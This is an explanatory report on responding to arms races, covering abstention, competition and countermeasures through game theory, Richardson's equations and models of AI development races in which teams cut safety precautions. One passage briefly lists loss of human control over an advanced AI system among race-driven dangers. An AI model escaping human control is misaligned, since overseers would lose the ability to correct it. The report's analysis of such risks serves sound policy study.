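# Responding to an arms race: abstaining, competing or investing in countermeasures

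## Three ways to respond to an arms race

An arms race is a build-up of weapons or military technology by rivals, each acting partly in reaction to the other. Well-known cases include the British and German battleship programmes before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear programmes after the Second. Many analysts now describe the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence as an arms race. A government, company or scientist facing an arms race can stay out, build the dangerous technology too, or invest in protection against it.

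An arms race differs from an ordinary build-up because it involves reacting to a rival. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) gave the example of the United States Navy of the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently did not grow in response to any other power, and he left it off his list of thirteen races beginning in 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors added how each race had ended. They listed five that ended in war after about five years on average, three that ended in arms control after about ten, and four that petered out after about twenty, while the American–Soviet race was still going. The editors took this as some support for Huntington's view that the danger of war falls as a race goes on. The support is weak, because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, and the Anglo-German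 naval race is counted as having petered out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war.

### What each response involves

Abstaining means not developing or not deploying a technology one could have, whether or not rivals do the same. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Jervis (1978) writes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that these opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead in the new weapon would not endanger the country. People who favour abstaining usually argue that it is safe to wait, and that building the technology would give the rival a reason to hurry and create something that could leak or go wrong.

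Competitive investment means developing the dangerous technology in order to lead, match or deter rivals. The American government did this with the hydrogen bomb. Jervis quotes one advocate as arguing, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." On this view, the technology is coming anyway, and the worst outcome is for only the rival to have it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do intellectual work across most fields at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so fast progress that others can observe might make the world more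 stable.

A countermeasure is an investment that reduces the harm a rival's technology can do, such as an interceptor, a vaccine or a software patch. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defender. Jervis compares missiles at $20,000 each with tanks at half a million dollars, but adds that later studies made this conclusion doubtful. Supporters favor countermeasures because they work whatever the rival intends, so a defender who can stop an attack doesn't need to trust the rival or threaten it.

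Most real policies combine these responses. Hedged abstention, for example, means abstaining while keeping enough research, stockpiles or monitoring to respond if a rival goes ahead. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 but continued research on defences against them. Jervis describes a similar case involving missile-carrying submarines. A government that does not want to hunt the other side's submarines may still want to research anti-submarine warfare, because otherwise it cannot know whether its own submarines are safe. To outsiders, that research looks much like the start of a programme to hunt submarines.

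Mixing policies also has drawbacks. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues about how to prevent attacks on AI projects, expects governments to combine defences, threats and reassurance, and thinks this sensible. But some of these policies conflict. A government cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicion but also improve its means of attack.

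### Four dangers

Saying that a policy "contains" a technology is vague unless one specifies the danger, and there are at least four. A rival may use the technology. Someone, including the side that built it for protection, may have an accident with it. It may spread to more actors through theft, sale or copying. Or the race itself may cause a war, because one side fears what the other is about to acquire.

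Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' work, lists the security crises that AI competition makes more likely, and most of them fit under these headings. Loss of human control over an advanced system is an accident. A terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon is a case of spread. A pre-emptive war, in which a government attacks because it believes a rival is close to a decisive capability, comes from the race. Brundage's "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before anyone can step in, is harder to place because it is both an accident and a war. Nuclear planners had a similar worry about a rogue order or a faulty warning system.

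The dangers need to be considered separately because a response can lower one and raise another. A government that doesn't build a weapon cannot have an accident with it or have its design stolen, but a rival may then be free to use the weapon without fearing retaliation in kind. Building the weapon can deter the rival, but it also creates another store of dangerous knowledge. Brundage notes that in 2025 the leading AI companies were still years from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, so a project meant to keep a country ahead could also end up giving its rivals the technology.

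Countermeasures have the same problem, though less obviously. According to Churchill, whom Jervis cites, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had finished its western fortifications and France could no longer march in, the countries of Central Europe would start to feel differently about their foreign policies. The forts made Germany safer from France but made Germany's eastern neighbours less safe, since France could no longer help them by attacking from the west.

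### Choosing when the result depends on the other side

In 1903 a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, a district near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Nicholson compared three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered the fourth outcome, in which neither side builds.

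The payoff matrix below shows all four outcomes, ranked for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Britain's number first. The rankings include two assumptions: that Russia's ranking mirrors Britain's, and that each side would rather be the only one with a railway than for neither side to have one.

| | Russia holds back | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Britain builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

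A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against the other player's choice. If Russia holds back, Britain gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If Russia builds, Britain gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is Britain's best reply in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for Russia. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other. The only one here is for both to build, although both would prefer that neither did.

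Nicholson's conclusion depends on a ranking he never gave. Suppose the railway costs so much that Britain would rather have no railways than be the only side with one, and Russia feels the same. Then 3 and 4 change places in the matrix. Each side's best reply is now to match the other, so neither choice is dominant. There are two equilibria, one where both build and one where neither does, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Game theorists call the original matrix a prisoner's dilemma and the altered one a stag hunt or trust dilemma. George Downs concludes in *Arms Race* that historical arms races have followed different patterns of incentives, and that no single strategy suits all of them.

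In the altered game, one can calculate how much trust restraint requires. If the numbers are treated as amounts instead of ranks, and p is Britain's estimate of the chance that Russia holds back, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to Britain and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above one half. If keeping surveyors and rails ready raises the value of being caught out from 1 to 1.5, the threshold drops to one third. The basic case for hedged abstention is that a side that loses less when it is wrong about its rival can hold back on weaker evidence. In the original game, the same hedge achieves nothing unless it makes being caught out less bad than racing.

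Jervis thinks the harm a state would suffer if a rival took advantage of its restraint drives arms competition more than anything else. When that harm would be small, a government can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other states' affairs.

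### The security dilemma

Nicholson described the British railway as a defensive advantage and the Russian one as an offensive advantage, though both would have run to the same district. The political scientist John Herz called the resulting problem the security dilemma: steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, even if neither wants a war. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he argued that groups with no authority above them acquire power to protect themselves from others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst.

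Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. In this report, the offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If 50 cents offsets a dollar, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival's response is smaller still, and the build-up levels off. If it takes two dollars to offset one, each response is larger than the last. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled such reactions with equations. Jervis distinguishes this spending balance from whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which matters more for the risk of war in a crisis.

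Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914, European governments thought the attacker would win quickly, so they armed heavily and felt strong pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

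The other condition is whether one can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort cannot cross a border, so a country with forts and little else threatens nobody much. Most weapons are less clear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Where the distinction does hold, peaceful governments can recognise each other by what they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying something else. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations:

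| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The worst case: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Most of history looks like this. |
| Weapons can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Governments get some warning. | The safest case: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

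The second condition is hard to meet for AI. Kreps observes that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, so outsiders have no measure of it comparable to a count of missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, add that military and civilian AI often do exactly the same thing. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, to make the military systems recognisable.

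Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that these conditions make little difference, because great powers are always in the dilemma and it almost always makes them compete. If that is right, a government gains little by choosing weapons that look defensive. At least one case supports Jervis. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each side less able to attack the other. But Jervis concedes that such treaties have been rare.

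### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Nuclear weapons do not fit the table neatly. Jervis accepted the general view that no defence could stop them, yet he placed them on the side where defence has the advantage. A country can protect enough missiles to strike back after any attack, and can do so for much less than an attacker would have to spend to destroy them. Deterrence keeps the attacker away. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, defines it as persuading an opponent not to take a step by convincing them that the likely losses exceed the gains.

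There are two main ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, usually by retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Schaub (2009) describes both with a single comparison, in which an opponent holds back when the expected value of defying the threat is lower than that of complying with it. Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding, brings a gain G if it does and a loss C either way, and leaving things as they are is worth V. The opponent attacks if pG − C is greater than V. With p at one half, G at 10, C at 2 and V at 1, attacking is worth 3, so the opponent attacks. Defences that cut p to one fifth reduce the value of attacking to 0, as does a threat that raises C to 5. Mueller's third approach, reassurance and reward, raises V instead. If V rises to 4, the opponent holds back because attacking is still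 worth only 3.

Countermeasures deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed (deterrence by denial). Competitive investment often deters by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment), though the same weapons may also help to defeat an attack. Both kinds of deterrence work by influencing a decision to attack, so they can do little about accidents.

A threat of punishment also has to be believable. Freedman writes that the hard question for the NATO allies during the Cold War was whether an American government would put American cities at risk to protect European ones. The defender also has to know who attacked, and after a cyberattack it may not. Denial avoids both difficulties, but the defender has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the defences have missed. Mueller adds that denial relies on attackers losing something by trying. If they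 lose almost nothing, as might be true of some attacks on AI projects, they have little reason not to try even when the chance of success is tiny.

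## How one side's arming changes the other's

A state that spends 50 cents to offset each dollar of a rival's arms, as in Jervis's example, is following a fixed rule. If both sides follow such rules, we can calculate where the build-up ends. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing these rules as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) thinks the equations have shaped the study of arms races much as supply and demand curves have the study of markets.

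### Richardson's equations

Suppose countries X and Y have arms at levels x and y. These could be numbers of warships or warheads, or annual spending. Richardson assumed that the levels change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which X adds to its arms. The term ky is X's reaction to Y's arms, and k is the strength of that reaction. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows X's arming, because arms are expensive and a country that already has many finds it harder to add more. The constant g, which he called grievance, covers X's reasons for arming that don't depend on how many arms Y has. It can be negative if X is well disposed towards Y. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for Y.

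The levels stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting each expression into the other gives the equilibrium:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

In the long run, Y responds to each extra unit of X's arms with l/b units of its own, and X responds to those with (k/a)(l/b) units. The build-up levels off if (k/a)(l/b) is less than one, or equivalently if ab > kl. If ab < kl and both grievances are positive, both arsenals grow without limit.

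For example, let a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 3. The race settles because ab, which is 4, is greater than kl, which is 1. If neither country reacted to the other, each would stop at 3/2, or 1.5. But each also adds half of whatever the other has, so each ends up with 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 and so on, which comes to 3. Half of each arsenal therefore exists only because of the other. The table shows where both countries end up if X changes its policy.

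| Case | X's arms | Y's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 3 |
| X abstains | 0 | 1.5 |
| X's defences make it react less (k = 0.5) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| The same defences also alarm Y (l = 1.5) | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Both react strongly (k = l = 2.5) | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| Both would react strongly, but X abstains | 0 | 1.5 |

If X abstains, Y's arms fall only to h/b, which is 1.5, because X's restraint doesn't reduce Y's grievance. X's position is also worse at first than these final levels suggest, because Y reduces its arms gradually and still has close to 3 units when X has just given up its own.

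Defences can lower both arsenals. If they make X less worried about Y's weapons, so that k falls to 0.5, Y ends up with 2.6 units. Y's own equation hasn't changed, but X has fewer weapons for Y to react to. However, Y may think X wants the defences so that it can attack without fearing a reply, which is a common complaint about missile defence. If l rises to 1.5 as a result, Y ends up with more arms than it started with. The break-even point is l = 4/3, so defences that halve X's reaction leave Y with a larger arsenal if they increase Y's reaction by more than a third.

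Abstention makes the biggest difference when both sides would react strongly. With k = l = 2.5, kl is 6.25 and the race grows without limit, but if X abstains, Y stops at 1.5. Runaway growth needs both sides to react, so either can end it by not reacting. Abstention can also end a race among more than two countries. Smith points out that three countries can have an unstable race even if each pair would settle. Suppose three identical countries each have a brake of 2 and react to each of the others with strength 1.5. Any two alone would settle, because 2 × 2 is more than 1.5 × 1.5, but all three together would not, because each reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 3, which is more than its brake. If one abstains, the race between the other two levels off.

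All these results assume that Y does nothing with its arms. The equations do not include a decision to use force, so they cannot show whether X is safe with no arms while Y has 1.5.

### Treating arming as a choice

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that states in such models react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack. A government that does choose would consider what it could gain from a rival's restraint, and might choose a level of arms very different from a fixed fraction of the rival's.

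Even a government that only wants protection may not follow Richardson's rule. *Resource Allocation in an Asymmetric Technology Race with Temporary Advantages* (Golany, Kress and colleagues, 2011) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on a countermeasure to a weapon, such as a roadside bomb or an anti-tank missile. The weapon does a certain amount of damage each month until the countermeasure is ready, and spending more makes it ready sooner. In the simplest case, where the weapon is already in use and the defender has to develop the countermeasure alone, the best amount to spend rises with the square root of the monthly damage, so a weapon that does four times the damage justifies only twice the spending. When both sides choose their budgets, the model has an equilibrium in which neither side would gain by changing its own. Golany and colleagues take this as a sign that such a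 race may stay within bounds.

For the choice between building and abstaining, Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, use a simpler set-up. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. Building costs c. A side that builds alone also gains μ from being ahead, so it gets μ − c, and a side that holds back alone loses d. If both build, neither is ahead and each gets −c. Baliga and Sjöström mostly assume that being behind hurts more than being ahead helps, and that building costs something. Without those two assumptions, the same set-up produces all four of the games that writers on arms races use most:

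| Game | μ, d, c | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 4, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Trust dilemma | 2, 4, 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Chicken | 4, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Deadlock | 2, 4, −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that abstains gets −4 instead of −1, because its rival's best reply is to build anyway. Repetition can change this if both sides expect to face the same choice every year, and each will hold back until the other builds and then build forever. The side that builds first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if a payoff next year is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds that cooperation also requires each government to be able to tell when the other has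 cheated and to respond in kind. Responding in kind can be hard even for a government that wants to, since arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon when the rival cancels one.

In the trust dilemma, each side does best to match the other, so abstaining is dangerous only if the rival doesn't notice it, doesn't believe it, or turns out to have different preferences.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both building is the worst outcome, as it would be in a race that made a catastrophic accident likely enough. If the rival is certain to build, abstaining is better, because it yields −2 rather than −3. So each side has a reason to seem determined to build. Oye thinks repetition can make matters worse in chicken, because a driver may refuse to swerve today to make the other swerve next time.

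Deadlock requires c to be negative, which means building is worth something even if the rival builds too. A weapon might bring a government prestige, for instance, or please an important group of supporters. Both sides then prefer racing to mutual restraint, so abstaining achieves nothing and they have nothing to negotiate. Oye advises analysts who see an arms race to consider deadlock first, as the likelier explanation, before asking why two governments failed to act on a common interest.

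Governments can also change the payoffs. Suppose X, in the prisoner's dilemma above, has a countermeasure that reduces what Y gains by being ahead from 2 to 0.5. Building alone now gives Y −0.5, so if X abstains, Y does best to abstain too. A countermeasure can therefore make X's restraint work when restraint alone would not have persuaded Y to hold back. But Oye warns that steps to reassure a rival may leave a state more exposed. A government that stations troops on an ally's border makes its promise to help more believable, though it also has more to lose if the ally lets it down.

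### Fear of what the rival might be

The table assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. But a government in a trust dilemma may suspect that its rival is one of the few that would build weapons whatever the other side did. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that even a small suspicion can grow as each side considers the other's suspicion. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this argument and finds conditions under which such a suspicion makes a race certain.

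Suppose that in their 2011 version μ is 1, d is 12, and each government's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. If it thinks the rival will build with probability p, it does better to build when its own cost is below 1 + 11p. Governments with costs below 1 build whatever the rival does, so the chance that the rival builds is at least 10%. Knowing this, a government with a cost below 2.1 also builds, which raises that chance to at least 21%. The same reasoning raises the cutoff to 3.31, then 4.64, 6.11, 7.72 and 9.49, and at the next step every government builds. In the only equilibrium, both governments always build, although there is an 81% chance that each would have been happy not to build if the other didn't.

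This result depends on there being no governments that would rather be caught behind than build. If costs range up to 20 instead of 10, 40% of possible governments would never build, so the chain of suspicion stops early and each side builds with a probability of only 11%. The distribution of costs also matters. In the 2004 paper, the fear spreads to everyone if, at every cost level c, the chance that the rival's cost is below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. If low-cost rivals are rare enough, this condition fails and restraint is possible. In Andrew Kydd's earlier model, states are either greedy or peaceful, and the fear doesn't spread when greedy states are sufficiently rare. The certain race therefore comes from doubt about where the rival falls on a whole range of keenness to build, and a small chance of meeting an aggressor isn't enough to cause it.

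Countermeasures reduce d, the harm from being behind. In the example with costs up to 10, reducing d from 12 to 5 for both sides lowers the chance that each builds from certainty to about 17%. If one side could visibly bind itself to abstain, its rival would build only if the rival's cost were below 1, which has a 10% chance. Competitive investment does nothing to reduce the fear, and in this example every possible rival prefers to build once it is sure the other side will.

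Openness about motives can alone be enough to stop the fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear cannot spread if both sides know one side's true cost. With the numbers above, if everyone knows that X's cost is at least 2.1, there is an equilibrium in which X does not build and Y builds only if it is in the 10% that always build.

Talking can also help, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both send a friendly message. Governments in between send a hostile one, because they care most about matching what the rival does and a hostile message removes the uncertainty. Two hostile messages lead to restraint, since a government set on arming would have pretended to be friendly. One message of each kind leads to a race.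 After two friendly messages, the peaceful governments hold back despite the risk that their rival is aggressive, because the in-between governments, whose fear would have spread to them, have identified themselves. If μ is small enough, talking reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero.

Peaceful governments will sometimes misjudge a rival's intentions. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as an aggressive leader who sent a friendly message. They also mention Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later made successful arms control agreements with it.

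More information doesn't always make conflict less likely, because weapons deter some rivals. In the 2011 paper, a small state may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and a powerful state might attack it. Proof that the weapons exist could bring an attack if the powerful state fears them, and so could proof that they don't exist if it wants the small state's resources. A small state that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces may be safest leaving the matter in doubt, as Saddam Hussein did in the 1990s. Inspections that settled the question could therefore lead to the war they were supposed to prevent.

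### When weapons accumulate and states can use them

In all four games, a side that is exploited in one round can still play the next. Fearon regards this as the main weakness of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of arms races. A state that restrains itself while its rival arms may lose a war, and then it can't punish the rival by returning to the race.

In his own model, two states start with no weapons. In each period both decide whether to build one unit, then see what the other has done and decide whether to attack. Weapons last forever, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many as the defender. If conquest is valuable enough compared with the cost of building, two identical states both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none, and then they stop without a war. They stop at one unit each if m is 3, two if m is 2, three if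 m is 1.5 and eleven if m is 1.1. If m is 1, so that the attacker needs no advantage, they never stop.

In this model, abstaining is most dangerous at the beginning. When m is 1.5, a state that skips any of the first three rounds faces certain attack or coercion. Once both states have three units, either can safely stop. The model therefore supports stopping at a sufficient level more than never starting. The exception is when the states value conquest too little to arm for it, so both can stay at zero. The less a rival can build before the other side notices, the lower the level at which both can stop, which is a reason to count monitoring as part of hedged abstention.

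Even when two states both want fewer weapons, it may be unsafe for either to cut alone. Suppose weapons are expensive to maintain and each state has four units when a change in technology makes three enough. A state that cuts to three while its rival keeps four may invite an attack, though both would be safe if they cut together. Fearon sees a role for arms control in cases like this, but not in preventing the original build-up, because no lower level would have been stable.

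The results change when the rivals have different aims. Fearon considers a greedy state that wants territory and a status quo state that doesn't. The status quo state arms to prevent an attack, and the greedy state has no reason to pay for weapons if it expects the other to keep up. But if the greedy state never built, the status quo state could save its money, and then the greedy state would want to build. In equilibrium, each therefore builds only with some probability, and neither can be sure what the other will do. On average the status quo state ends up with more weapons, so a larger arsenal isn't good evidence of aggressive aims. In Fearon's five sets of illustrative numbers, the race usually ends peacefully after the status quo state builds and the greedy state doesn't, and the chance of war is below 2%. If both have built once, the chance of war from that point ranges from about 2%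 to 46%.

If one state can build weapons faster, the slower one can't catch up by building whenever its rival does, because the ratio between their arsenals stays the same. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the weapons, and winning would increase its resources by 80%. The faster state then attacks at the start if it builds more than 1.25 times as fast. If its advantage is smaller, both states are certain to build at first, and the risk of war comes later. For a state that is behind, competing may therefore use up resources without making it safer, although abstaining would leave it even weaker. Fearon describes this part of the analysis as preliminary.

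Two states that expect a long and expensive arms race before either is secure may prefer to fight immediately. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a state that spends heavily on deterrence gains less from peace, which gives its rival a reason to arm more. In that model, states can agree to limit their forces, but only down to the level at which one of them would want to attack.

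Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and finds that as the attacker's advantage grows, the states' welfare first falls and then rises. Most of these other results suggest instead that an advantage for attackers makes everyone worse off. If Trager's finding holds, a countermeasure that moves the balance somewhat towards defence won't necessarily leave both sides better off.

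### Fitting Richardson's model to real spending

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially on both sides, as it would if kl were larger than ab, and he took this as support for the model. As Smith explains, this evidence is weak because spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and armed forces were pushing for more regardless of the other side, or if both countries were reacting to a third.

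Later researchers estimated the reactions directly by testing whether one country's spending helps to predict the other's. They had to make many choices that the theory doesn't settle, such as whether to measure arms by spending, share of national income or number of warheads, and how long a government takes to react. Comparisons of spending can also change a good deal with the exchange rate. A country's spending last year usually predicts its spending this year very well, which leaves little for the rival's arms to explain. If a test fails, the cause may be a poor choice of measure, and a researcher who tries enough versions may eventually find one that fits. Richardson saw the coefficient a as fatigue, but it could equally be the speed at which a country approaches a planned level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia.

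Smith reports that most surveys of this research, including Dunne and Smith's *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's kind. Even for the American–Soviet race, the results are ambiguous and depend on the exact form of the equation. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) likewise reports that research using many methods and datasets had found little sign of clear-cut arms races, with particularly poor results for Greece and Turkey.

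India and Pakistan are the best example supporting the model. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fits a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. This may be because total spending no longer measured what each side feared most.

Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Dieter Senghaas argued that the histories of individual weapons show governments arming mainly for domestic reasons. If he is right, Richardson's l is close to zero and Y's arms depend almost entirely on h and b, so Y would arm at about the same rate whether X abstained or built up. The spending data are too weak to rule this out for most pairs of rivals, so a government usually cannot reliably estimate l from past budgets.

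## How competition erodes safety, and when stopping pays

In Richardson's and Fearon's models, the danger comes from weapons that a rival might use. Some technologies are also dangerous to build, and a government in a hurry may take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the first atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues went on worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government pressed ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

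### Why teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

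A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters to winning, compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities are usually far apart, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

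Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all n teams start at the same safety level s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

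If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, and the race is most dangerous when all the teams happen to be weak. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two. For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.3, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below 0.3. That gives it at most a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to it. This is just as good, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, it would. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

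These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In all these cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting corners only adds risk.

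More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by being reckless. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

Lower enmity always helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If the companies value the causes they give to as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. When all capabilities are public, that would reduce the risk in the table from 67% to 42%. However, the losers would have to trust the winner to pay, and by then the winner might be powerful enough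 to obstruct the courts.

### Close races and open secrets

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model two states compete, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how far a small lead in performance settles it. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, so both states stay careful. Risk generally rises with m, although when capabilities are public it falls slightly in the simulations once m passes 20.

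When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race between bitter rivals and find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when the race is more decisive (m above about 6) and safer when it is less so. Close rivals have the strongest reason to cut corners in a decisive race, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. Openness should therefore reduce accidents early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, but may increase them near the end of a close race. Kreps's hope that observable progress would make the world more stable was about war, and it may not hold for accidents.

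The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive and therefore less safe. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised the stakes whatever the physicists knew. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the American missile programme as an example of a state wrongly thinking it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that the Americans hurried, but they could have done so without neglecting safety.

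Two extensions of the model make the outlook worse. If the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each state's precautions burden only itself but benefit both. A state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters will also lower its standards when its rival cares less.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

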